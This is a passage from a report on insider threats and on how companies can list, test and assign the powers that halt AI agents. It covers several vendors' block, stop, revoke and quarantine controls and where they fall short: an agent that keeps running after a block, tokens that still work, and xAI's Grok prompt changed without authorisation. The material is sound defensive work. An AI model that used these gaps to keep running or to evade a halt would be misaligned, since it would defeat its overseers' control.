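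According to Davis's source, Twitter had discussed special protection for verified or high-profile accounts before the incident but had never introduced it. At some point afterwards, it gave Trump's account such protection. When hackers took over the accounts of Joe Biden and others in July 2020, Trump's was unaffected. The New York Times, quoted by Trusted Reviews, reported that his account had extra protection "after past incidents", citing an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed Twitter employee. The White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, said only that the attacks had not jeopardised the account, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Twitter said that certain VIP accounts had extra protections, according to Fortune (2020).

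None of them said what the protection was, and the hackers may never have tried to take the account, so the fact that it wasn't taken is weak evidence that the protection worked. Twitter had also chosen which accounts to protect, and any protection Biden's account had did not keep the hackers out.

### People leaving their jobs

Unlike Duysak, Sudhish Ramesh no longer had a right to log in when he acted. He had resigned as an engineer at the network equipment company Cisco in April 2018. According to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, he had spent almost two years on a team that dealt with automation and access to data, and this gave him access to the rented Amazon servers behind WebEx Teams, Cisco's video-meeting and messaging service. On September 24, he got back in with his Amazon key, a credential that lets both people and programs give commands.

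Ramesh then ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*, the deletion shut down more than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. The deletion exposed no customer data. Ramesh pleaded guilty and received two years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

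He removed the machines that the accounts depended on instead of suspending the accounts themselves, so a company that guarded only its "suspend" button would have missed him. Cisco's customers would have noticed the failure quickly, but by then the machines were gone, and rebuilding them took far longer than Twitter's 11 minutes.

Cancelling the key in April would have prevented all of this. Like the certificates in the 2026 help-desk intrusions, such a key can keep working after the person's ordinary login is closed, so it is easy to overlook when an employee leaves. Requiring a second person's approval to delete more than a set number of machines would have offered some protection even if Cisco had forgotten the key. Watching for angry former employees might not have identified Ramesh, since the court documents give no motive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer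 Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack*, and he admitted to recklessness, which means disregarding a substantial risk of harm.

Davis Lu's employer disabled his account promptly, but doing so triggered the damage. Lu had been a software developer since 2007 at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites a Cleveland.com report that it was Eaton, which makes power management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems.

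The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes three ways Davis Lu sabotaged his employer's network. He wrote loops that kept starting new tasks without ending the old ones, until the server crashed or hung and nobody could log in. He deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his entry in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing employees' accounts. He named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

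On September 9, 2019, the company put Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The code locked out thousands of users around the world, and the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, a second announcement of the same sentence, says Lu lost his job that day, but both announcements date the end of his employment to October, so leave seems more likely. On the day he had to return the laptop, he deleted encrypted data from it. Investigators found that he had searched for ways to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

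The loops were causing crashes by August 4, more than a month before the lockout, so the company had a warning that something was wrong with its software. The kill switch had no visible effect until it was triggered. The company had already reduced Davis Lu's access, as least privilege would suggest, but he could still put code on a server that everyone relied on. The most direct protection would have been for a second developer to review new code before it ran, because that developer would have had good reason to ask why the company's logins depended on whether Lu still worked there.

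Keeping a departing developer's account active while someone searches for such traps would be risky, because he could use the time to do more harm. A company can instead block him from logging in but still let other software find his account in the directory. Lu's trap would also work against halting an AI agent. If other programs check whether the agent's account is active, disabling the account could stop them too, whether or not anyone intended it.

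### Staff who take bribes

Ramesh and Lu acted for themselves, but in September 2020 federal prosecutors in Seattle charged six people with paying Amazon insiders to act for others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) summarises the indictment. The defendants advised independent merchants who sell through Amazon's website, and from at least 2017 they allegedly paid more than $100,000 to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. One of the six, Nishad Kunju, allegedly took bribes himself as a seller-support worker in Hyderabad, India, before becoming a consultant and paying his former colleagues.

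According to the indictment, the corrupt workers were paid to use their access to Amazon's network to wrongfully suspend the accounts of their clients' competitors. The Columbian reported that some consultants called their attacks on competitors "takedowns". The workers also passed on details of rivals' revenue, customers and suppliers. They explained how Amazon's algorithms worked, which helped the consultants bury rival products under fake negative reviews.

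The insiders also took bribes to reinstate merchants and products that Amazon had removed, including dietary supplements that had drawn safety complaints and household electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. Sometimes a worker helped write a merchant's appeal and then approved it. The reinstated merchants and products made more than $100 million in sales, or about $1,000 for every dollar the indictment says the defendants paid in bribes. Sales are not profit, but a ratio that large explains why a merchant would pay. The power to undo a halt to an AI agent therefore needs as much protection as the power to order one. Otherwise, one bribed employee could restart a dangerous agent that the company had stopped.

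The scheme ran for over three years, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Courts sentenced three of the five defendants based in the United States to between 10 and 20 months in prison and the other two to probation with home confinement. Kunju has not appeared in court. The outcome confirms the bribery, the forged documents and the fake reviews. The IRS does not mention the suspension of competitors' accounts, so that claim is best treated as an allegation.

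Amazon's support workers needed the power to reinstate merchants, and some needed the power to suspend them, so a better safeguard would have been to keep workers from choosing their cases. If a computer assigns each appeal at random to one of several hundred workers, a briber who controls ten of them will usually get an honest one. A worker who helps write an appeal should also never decide it.

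Criminals paid insiders to copy customer data from Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase (2025) said that the criminals had offered cash to overseas support agents, and that a small group of these agents had copied records from the company's support tools. The criminals wanted a list of customers they could contact while posing as Coinbase, to trick them into handing over their cryptocurrency. The stolen data included account balances, transaction histories, and images of driving licences and passports, according to Security Affairs.

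Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase confirms insider breach impacting nearly 70K users amid $20M extortion attempt* puts the number of people affected at 69,461. It dates the breach to December 26, 2024, and its detection to May 11, 2025, when the attackers demanded $20 million to keep the data private. According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), Coinbase had already caught individual agents in the preceding months collecting information they did not need for their work, dismissed them and warned customers who might be affected. It realised that one attacker had recruited them all only after the demand arrived. The company had treated each dismissal as the end of a case, even though several agents misbehaving in the same way was good evidence of an organised campaign.

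Coinbase refused to pay, offered the same $20 million as a reward for information about the attackers, and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported that the breach could cost Coinbase as much as $400 million, or nearly $6,000 for each person affected.

Coinbase's security chief told Fortune (2025) that all the bribed agents worked in India, and the company responded in part by opening a support centre in the United States. Moving the work may help if better-paid staff are harder to bribe, but Duysak worked in San Francisco, and so did a Twitter employee who accepted far more money than most support agents could hope for. It would be more effective to let agents open only the records of customers who have asked for help, a limit that would also have protected Obama's account in 2009. The attackers would then have had to wait for their victims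 to call, or file false requests in their names, and would have found it much harder to build a list of tens of thousands of customers.

### Advertisements for insiders

Criminals also look for insiders on the forums and chat channels where they do business. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Flashpoint, a company that monitors these places, counted an average of 34 distinct posts a day that sought insiders or offered their services, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. In July 2026 it found 12,653 posts, but only 1,132 of them were distinct, so the average advertisement appeared about eleven times. Three quarters of the distinct posts came from people who said they were insiders with access to sell.

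A second security company, Intel 471, found a different balance in a much smaller sample. Of its 85 records, 45 concerned recruitment, 15 were claims to have an insider's access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that relied on insiders (Pogorelec, 2026, *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*). Some recruiters wanted people to apply for a job at a chosen company and then misuse the position. Others wanted an existing employee to do a single task, such as looking up a customer, resetting an account or rerouting a shipment. Buyers and sellers used or proposed escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, because neither side had much reason to trust the other.

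These figures count advertisements, not completed abuse. Someone who claims to work at a phone company may have no job there and may keep the buyer's deposit, and a real employee may find no buyer. Intel 471's sample does not measure how common insider threats are in any industry. Intel 471 and Flashpoint also sell intelligence about such threats, and Flashpoint advises its readers to buy intelligence from outside providers. However, the counts miss any recruiter who approaches employees privately, as Coinbase's attackers did. The advertisements are good evidence that a market exists and that account resets are for sale, but they do not show how likely a given company is to employ someone who would take the money.

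### Employees working for a government

A government that recruits an insider may care more about a few accounts than about money. Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), he met Bader Binasaker in June 2014. Binasaker was a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Twitter limited gifts to employees to $100, but in London that December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000.

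The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. About a week later Abouammo looked it up in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address, which can help locate the user's internet connection. He looked it up on six more days over the next ten weeks. In February 2015 he looked up the email address behind @HSANATT, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. Binasaker sent $100,000 that month to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name, and two more payments of the same size after Abouammo had left Twitter.

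Abouammo denied passing on any private data. The trial judge acknowledged there was no direct evidence that he had, but found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence. A jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. His sentence was three and a half years. The appeal court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors had charged him in the wrong district on one count, falsifying an invoice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling did not address whether he had looked up the accounts. He had left prison in June 2025, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports.

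Abouammo introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running and had access to more user data than Abouammo. Alzabarah first accessed the @mujtahidd account on May 21, 2015, a week after meeting Binasaker in Washington, and kept doing so until at least September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* alleges that Saudi agents obtained information about known critics and thousands of other users. Twitter questioned Alzabarah in December. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, resigned by email on the way and later worked for a foundation that Binasaker ran. He has never stood trial.

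The possible harm to users was far worse than a lost account. Twitter could restore Trump's account in 11 minutes, but no company can undo the disclosure of a critic's name to a government. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over satirical tweets, and that he had since disappeared. The appeal court's account does not link his arrest to a particular look-up by either employee.

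Even a complete log protects people only if someone reads it. Twitter's Profile Viewer logged each look-up, and prosecutors could later use those records to date the look-ups to the day. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone at Twitter questioned Abouammo's look-ups before he left in May 2015. Alzabarah's went on for months, and the company questioned him only after a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed him. Twitter's logging may also have been incomplete. Peiter Zatko, its security chief from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a complaint to the US government that the company kept no record of what engineers did in its live systems.

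Comparing look-ups with employees' duties would have exposed much of this. An engineer who keeps servers running has no evident reason to open a dissident's profile over four months. Abouammo's look-ups are a harder case because his job included handling complaints about impostors, so he could have given a plausible reason for opening @HSANATT. But he had no such reason to keep returning to @mujtahidd, and a rule that flagged repeated visits to one account without an open complaint would have alerted a supervisor.

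Managers in Abouammo's position could pass on requests, such as to verify an account, but a different team decided them. In March 2015 he wrote to Binasaker that "we will delete evil". Whatever he meant, he could look up a critic with only his own login, but Twitter's rules did not let him decide a complaint against that critic by himself.

### People who can get round the checks

In the Twitter cases, the company's leaders could have required a second person to approve the workers' actions. Someone who can bypass the approval process is harder to control. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X, formerly Twitter. It follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and users normally do not see. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed that prompt without authorisation, according to an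 xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI published its explanation the next day, by which time it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It said that it had a review process for changes to the prompt and that someone had circumvented it. The public explanation left out who did this and how. Users saw the results almost at once because Grok posted them in public. The full extent of the damage was harder to establish. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

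It was the second such incident in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, blamed a rogue employee and said the company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out. Both explanations rest only on the word of xAI, which has an obvious interest in blaming one person. If they are true, they are still worrying, because each time a single employee was able to rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that anyone on X could use.

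xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing its prompts, and it announced a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, provided that the published text matches the one in use. The promised block on unreviewed changes would do more, but only if software enforces it. If the live system accepts a new prompt only when a second person has approved that exact text, an employee in a hurry or with a grudge cannot simply skip the step. As in CISA's advice on device-management software, changing or switching off the rule itself must need a second person too.

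Neither change halted Grok, but someone with the same access could have done so. An employee who can rewrite an agent's instructions can tell it to refuse every task, even if the company never authorized them to suspend it.

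## Listing every power that can stop an agent

Someone can stop an AI agent without using the command that blocks it, by cancelling its credentials, switching off its server or cutting off its access to its AI model. Sudhish Ramesh similarly shut down WebEx accounts by deleting the servers they ran on. The company has to list every power that can stop an agent before it can decide who should hold each one.

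A good way for a company to make the list is to start with what a working agent needs. Most agents need an entry in a registry, the catalogue where people and programs find them. They need an identity, which lets them obtain access tokens, the short-lived digital credentials that give access to other systems. They also need computing resources, access to a model, and tools such as a database or a mailbox. For each of these, the company writes down every command that could take it away and every person or program able to give that command. It then adds the rules that halt agents automatically, and finally the people who could give themselves a power on the list.

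Each entry should state how many accounts can give the command, how many agents it affects, how fast it works, what keeps running afterwards and how to undo it. The description of what keeps running needs particular care, because suppliers use words like "block" and "kill switch" for very different actions.

### Block, stop and delete in Microsoft's products

Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Microsoft's Agent 365 service between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November, according to Microsoft (2026). Administrators manage these agents from the Microsoft 365 admin center, which has separate commands for blocking, stopping and deleting them.

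Microsoft summarises blocking as preventing anyone in the organisation from using the agent, but its detailed instructions describe a narrower effect. For an agent built in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two of Microsoft's simpler tools, a block covers Copilot, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 products. For an agent built in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for programmers, the instructions limit the block to Copilot Chat. Microsoft's separate Foundry guidance adds Teams and confirms that the agent stays fully functional everywhere else. An administrator who blocks a Foundry agent that is deleting files may therefore see it vanish from Copilot while it goes on deleting them, and might not realise for hours that the halt has failed.

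Stopping a Foundry agent removes its computing resources and makes it unavailable everywhere. Microsoft recommends this over deletion because an administrator can start the agent again. But the stop command works only on agents that developers have published for others to use, which Microsoft calls agent applications. Of the two commands, only deletion works on an unpublished agent. Someone who must act quickly and knows only these commands might delete an agent that they could have halted safely by disabling its identity.

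Stopping an application halts all its deployments (its running copies), but the start button restarts only the most recent one. An administrator has to start any others through an API.

An administrator can permanently delete an Agent Builder agent, which also deletes its files. The change can take up to 24 hours to reach every user, and until then people may still see the agent in their lists but can't use it.

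These commands can affect more than the intended agent. If several organisations use the same Foundry application, stopping or deleting it removes it for all of them. Foundry agents also share computing and storage within a project, so an action on the project affects every agent in it. The "No users" option in the settings of Microsoft's admin center removes everyone's access to agents across the organisation at once.

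Some agents run on employees' own computers and need no company server. Microsoft (2026) offers policies that block common ways of running one such agent, OpenClaw. Companies set these policies in Intune, the device-management console that attackers used against Stryker. Other suppliers' products can give their operators the same power. Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* lists commands that create such an Intune policy or delete the template behind a group of agents. A company's inventory needs to include any such tool it uses and everyone who can operate it.

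### Revoking an agent's identity or tokens

Revoking an agent's access means cancelling the identity or tokens it uses to log in. The agent's program may keep running, but it can no longer open the systems that require them. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can do this in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, for one agent, a group or an organisation's whole tenant (its own area of Microsoft's cloud).

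An Agent ID Administrator can disable one agent's identity or a blueprint, the template from which Entra creates agent identities. When a blueprint is disabled, no agent created from it can log in. A Conditional Access Administrator can set a policy that refuses tokens to all agent identities in the tenant, including those that other people created.

Blueprints can extend an administrator's reach beyond their own organisation. According to *Entra Agent ID* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026), a software supplier may publish one blueprint that many customers use, with up to 250 agents in each customer's tenant. The blueprint holds the credential for all of those agents, so whoever controls the blueprint can log in as any of them. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft has relabelled the disable command "Disable in all tenants"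 and now warns that using it can make agents fail in other organisations. The new label is an improvement, since an administrator might reasonably have assumed that "Disable" affected only their own company.

The tenant-wide policy does not apply when an agent uses a token issued in the name of a signed-in person or has its own user account. Microsoft provides two more policies for those cases and advises administrators to apply all three if they want to stop every agent. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may log in as ordinary applications, which a policy aimed at agent identities does not cover.

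Halting an agent and restoring it can also require different people. Each agent in Entra can have a sponsor, a person responsible for it. The sponsor can disable the agent but needs an owner or administrator to enable it again. This lets someone who knows the agent's work act quickly, but a sponsor who disables the wrong agent can't correct the mistake alone.

Okta, another identity company, advertises a feature of its Okta for AI Agents service as an "instant kill switch" with containment across every system. Its support staff describe a slower procedure. According to Okta's support article, as it stood in June 2026, an administrator must:

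1. disable the agent's record;
2. disable the application linked to it;
3. disable the authorization server, which issues its tokens.

After all three steps the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If a token lasts an hour, the agent could have most of an hour left. Okta also describes Universal Logout, which can revoke all of an agent's tokens instantly. The inventory should therefore have separate entries for the three steps and for revoking existing tokens. The third step will also halt any other applications that depend on the same authorization server.

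No step in Okta's procedure was automatic in June. The company told customers who wanted a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for staff. Okta planned to add automatic triggers, so customers should check whether the current release includes them.

### Cutting off models and tools

A company can also halt an agent by cutting off its access to the AI model it uses to decide what to do. Some companies send all requests to models through a gateway, which checks who sent each request before passing it on. MuleSoft sells one, and its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how staff can quarantine an agent at the gateway.

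One set of rules at MuleSoft's gateway flags suspicious behaviour, such as leaking personal data, and another blocks quarantined agents. Only a person can quarantine an agent, and the system logs who did it. Staff can lift the quarantine within seconds. But the quarantine covers only the gateway connections where the company has installed the blocking rules, so an agent with another route to a model can keep working.

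MuleSoft's blocking rules also have a field where an administrator can enter the identifiers of agents to block. MuleSoft tells customers to leave it empty in normal operation. Anyone with permission to edit the rules could use the field to halt an agent without going through the review page, so the inventory should include it. The field is easy to miss because it appears in the rule settings rather than with the list of flagged agents.

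Security suppliers are adding similar controls. In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a kill switch for access to AI models and described it as a foundation for halting agents across its products. The model's provider can also cut off access, for example by closing the company's account. Any employee who can cancel the agents' access key to the model can do the same.

People who manage the tools an agent uses can also stop it, though they may not think of themselves as having power over agents. A database administrator who changes a password halts every agent that logs in with it. People who control computing capacity or billing can halt agents too. Microsoft instructs customers who want to shut off Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, to delete all the computing capacity they have bought for it, which also halts its agents.

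Business software adds other ways to stop an agent. In June 2026, a post on ServiceNow's customer forum listed ways to do this on its platform, which companies use to manage internal requests and other routine work. An employee without an administrator role can cancel a running workflow from a menu. An administrator can end the underlying process, or switch the agent off so that it starts no new work. The agent may start again on the next request if an employee cancels the current run but leaves the trigger active, and the current run may continue if an administrator only switches the agent off.

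The post said that ServiceNow's own kill switch was still a month or two away. By late July, ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, was saying the company had one, as Moore reported in *'We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue'* (2026). Anthony's *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (2026) reports that in September the company described containment as a graduated response that takes account of the business process an agent supports.

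### Rules that halt agents automatically

A program that halts agents needs its own entry in the inventory. Microsoft has expanded this kind of automation since mid-2026. In October it announced a continuously updated risk score for each agent, as Riley reported in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (2026). As the score rises, the agent might first lose the ability to change anything, then need a person's approval for important actions, and finally lose its computing resources. Microsoft also introduced Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that investigate a change in another agent's score and can contain that agent without human approval. The risk score reached public preview in November.

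Microsoft also provides a ready-made policy that blocks any agent its software rates as high risk. Anyone who can edit such a policy can halt many agents at once by extending it to lower risk ratings. If receiving suspicious instructions raises an agent's rating, even an outsider may be able to get the agent blocked by sending it such instructions. The inventory should therefore record what evidence each policy relies on and who can influence that evidence.

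Other rules halt agents for inactivity. A Microsoft policy in preview notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. That makes sense for abandoned agents, but it would also disable one that runs only in January, to prepare the annual accounts. Nobody would have ordered that halt, and the finance department might not notice until the following January.

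Documentation does not always make clear which rules a product contains. Microsoft's *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025), a product plan that the company had marked as launched by May 2026, includes rules for blocking risky agents and deleting inactive ones. But Microsoft's instructions for the settings page list only two rules, one for installing Microsoft's agents and one for assigning ownerless agents to a manager. The instructions may be outdated, or Microsoft may have put the other features elsewhere. A company can find out only by checking its own console.

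### Powers that lead to other powers

An employee who can't halt an agent may be able to gain that power within a minute. Microsoft documents one example. Its most powerful role, Global Administrator, does not automatically include access to the computing resources behind Foundry agents. If a Global Administrator opens the page of an agent they lack permission to stop, the admin center prompts them to raise their own access and assign themselves the role they need. Microsoft tells them to give up the extra access afterwards, but they have to remember to do it.

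Other indirect powers include assigning roles, editing the rules for automatic halts, resetting an administrator's login, and rewriting an agent's instructions, as happened with Grok's prompt.

The company can find these powers by working backwards from each role in the inventory. It asks who can assign the role, who can reset the logins of the people who hold it, and who controls their computers. It adds those people to the inventory and asks the same questions about them, until it finds no one new. The search often ends with a few senior administrators and the help desk. If help-desk staff can reset the login of someone who can halt every agent, they can in effect halt every agent, and so can anyone who fools them by telephone.

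### When no one administrator reaches every agent

In an open network, agents run on many companies' systems and work together without a common administrator. Nobody can halt them all, so an attacker can't do it by stealing a single password. But a registry can remove the entries of many agents, a hosting company can switch off its customers' servers, and a model provider can refuse requests from every agent built on its model.

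These powers have different effects. Removing a registry entry keeps new users from finding an agent, but people who already have its address may still be able to reach it. Switching off the server halts the agent unless its owner has a copy elsewhere. An agent that loses access to its model stops for good unless it can switch to another provider.

Companies are also connecting these separate systems. By the end of December 2026, Microsoft plans to give Entra identities to agents on connected platforms run by Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so that a customer can revoke their access in one place. This would make a necessary halt faster, but it would also give whoever controls the customer's Entra administration a power that was previously divided among those platforms. An agent with other credentials could keep working on its original host.

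In August, Microsoft (2026) also released a public preview that lets outside IT firms and large companies block agents across all the tenants they manage. A client of an outside IT firm should list the firm's staff in its own inventory, since any of them with the right role can block the client's agents.

For each outside registry, host or model provider, a company needs to know who can remove its agents and on what grounds, whether it would get notice, and how it could appeal. The contract or published rules should cover these points. If they don't, the company should assume the provider can halt its agents without warning.

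### Testing the list

The company should try each command on a harmless test agent and watch what keeps running. The test agent needs a task that repeats every few seconds, such as writing the time to a file, so staff can see exactly when it stops. They should then undo the halt and check that everything has come back. This test would reveal the narrow reach of Microsoft's block and the tokens that still work after Okta's three steps.

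Nobody should test a halt of the whole organisation this way. Microsoft's access policies have a report-only mode, which shows the agents a policy would have blocked but does not block them. The company should repeat its checks after every significant product update, because Microsoft and ServiceNow each changed what their customers could halt between June and December 2026.

### Grading each power by reach and reversibility

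Once the list is complete, the company can grade each power in two ways. Reach is the widest group that one command can affect: one agent, several or all agents in one organisation, or agents in many organisations. Reversibility describes what happens if the company notices the halt within, say, a week:

- **Resumable:** the agent carries on after someone reverses the command.
- **Resumable with loss:** the agent can work again, but someone has to rebuild part of it or repeat lost work.
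- **Permanent:** nobody can bring the agent back, except by building a new one.

The grade can depend on the agent. A halt is resumable if the agent saves its progress after each step, but an agent that keeps hours of unfinished work in memory loses that work when stopped. Even a resumable halt can do lasting harm if the agent misses a deadline while stopped.

Deleting an Entra blueprint shows why the time limit matters. According to Microsoft, the deletion moves the blueprint to a recycle bin, and a background process that may start hours or even days later deletes all the agent identities created from it. If an administrator restores the blueprint's presence in the tenant before that process starts, all the agent identities are kept. Once the process has deleted them, someone has to restore each identity individually, and after 30 days they can no longer be restored.

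The 30-day recovery period protects against mistakes better than against malice, because an administrator can empty the recycle bin early. Permanent deletion is a separate power and needs its own entry. In December, Microsoft (2026) introduced a preview feature that prevents permanent deletion of critical Entra objects for the first seven days. A company that relies on this feature should check that it covers agent identities and blueprints.

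### A company with 400 agents

A hypothetical company has 400 agents, all with Entra identities and all able to save their progress. Of these, 200 are staff assistants created from one internal blueprint, and 60 are invoice agents created from a blueprint that two customers also use for 40 agents of their own. The company's developers have built 90 unpublished Foundry agents and ten published Foundry applications, one of which the customers share. The remaining 40 agents run on Amazon's platform and reach their models through a MuleSoft gateway.

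Three employees are Global Administrators. Two others manage agents in the admin center, two manage agent identities and two manage access policies. Thirty developers hold the Foundry User role across all projects, and one of them is also a Foundry Owner, the role needed to stop an application. One engineer has the roles needed to delete blueprints, and four analysts can quarantine agents at the gateway. The company also wrote a program that blocks any agent whose spending passes a limit. The company's software accepts a new limit only after a second developer approves it.

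| Power | Agents affected | Reach | Reversibility | Accounts that can use it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a published Foundry application in the admin center | 1, in some products only | One agent | Resumable | 5 |
| Stop the Foundry application that customers share | 1 | Many organisations | Resumable | 4 |
| Disable the invoice blueprint in all tenants | 100 | Many organisations | Resumable | 5 |
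| Refuse tokens to all agents, using all three policies | 400 | One organisation | Resumable | 5 |
| Quarantine an agent at the gateway | 1 | One agent | Resumable | 4 |
| Delete an unpublished Foundry agent | 1 | One agent | Permanent | 33 |
| Delete the staff assistants' blueprint | 200 | One organisation | Resumable with loss | 4 |
| Lower the spending limit to zero | Up to 400 | One organisation | Resumable | 0 |

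A single account can exercise seven of the eight powers. Each Global Administrator can exercise six of them, so one stolen Global Administrator login could halt all 400 agents and 40 more at the customers, and could permanently delete 90 of them.

Deleting an agent is the only permanent power in the table, and it has the largest number in the last column. Microsoft requires the Foundry Owner role to stop a published application, but the less privileged Foundry User role is enough to delete an unpublished agent. All 30 developers can therefore delete agents that none of them can stop. Each deletion affects only one agent, but a developer could write a short program that deletes all 90 in turn.

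If someone deletes the staff assistants' blueprint and the background process has run, the company must restore 200 identities one by one. At two minutes each, that would take one person six hours and forty minutes.

Indirect powers change some of these numbers. If two help-desk supervisors can reset any administrator's login, seven accounts rather than five can halt all 400 agents. If the person who runs the company's code repository can switch off the requirement for a second developer, that person can then change the spending limit alone. The company can now decide which roles should keep each power and which commands need a second person, starting with those that are permanent or affect other organisations.

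## Choosing who holds halt authority and how they prove their identity

Once a company has listed every power that can stop its agents, it has to decide who should hold each one, for how long, and how they prove who they are. It should first divide duties among several people, because even a well-guarded login is dangerous if its owner can do everything.

### Dividing the work

Someone has to investigate agents that may be misbehaving, halt and restart them, and assign the roles that let people do these things. If one person does all of this, they can halt an agent out of spite, write the report that justifies it and then refuse to restart it, and an intruder with their login can do the same.

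Investigators need to read an agent's records but not change anything. In 2026 Microsoft introduced the AI Reader role, which lets people view agents but not act on them. The people who halt agents need little more than a reversible command to halt the agents they look after.

If someone halts an agent for safety reasons, a different person should decide whether to restart it, since a bribed worker could otherwise undo the halt. But a wrongful halt would then last until the second person responds, so several people should be able to restart agents. In Entra, sponsors can already disable an agent but not enable it again.

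People who assign roles can give themselves any power, so dividing duties among staff can't fully restrain them. But if they normally hold no halt authority, they have to assign it to themselves before using it, and the company can set an alert for that assignment.

Microsoft has combined several of these jobs in its AI Administrator role. *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026), a March notice to Microsoft customers, lists the role's new powers. Holders can now create, change and delete agents, manage the agents' credentials, see which agents Microsoft's software flags as risky, and approve most requests from apps and agents for access to the organisation's data. *Ai Administrator* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that by late June the listed powers also included restoring deleted agent identities.

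One AI Administrator can therefore investigate an agent, delete its identity and restore it. The power over credentials matters more than it may seem, because someone who adds a credential to an agent and keeps a copy can log in as that agent and do whatever it has permission to do.

Three important powers still need a higher role:

- Only a Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator can approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach an organisation's mail, files and user accounts. These permissions let a program act without a signed-in user.
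- An AI Administrator can't give themselves access to the computing resources behind a Foundry agent. Microsoft tells them to ask the agent's owner, or a Global Administrator if they can't reach the owner.
- In Microsoft's system for temporary roles, only a Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator can manage other administrators' Entra roles, according to Microsoft.

Microsoft expanded the AI Administrator role so that companies would not need a Global Administrator for routine work on agents. This makes sense because a Global Administrator's login is far more useful to a thief. But if a company gives the AI Administrator role to everyone who works with agents, a thief can target any of their logins instead. Microsoft has offered narrower roles, including Agent ID Administrator, since November 2025 (Asböck, 2026, *Update to the AI Administrator role in Microsoft 365*).

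According to Asböck's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365*, someone with the narrower Agent ID Administrator role can see all agents that have an Entra identity, but needs the AI Administrator role to see every agent in Agent 365. Giving that person the AI Reader role as well should let them see the rest without adding any power to change agents.

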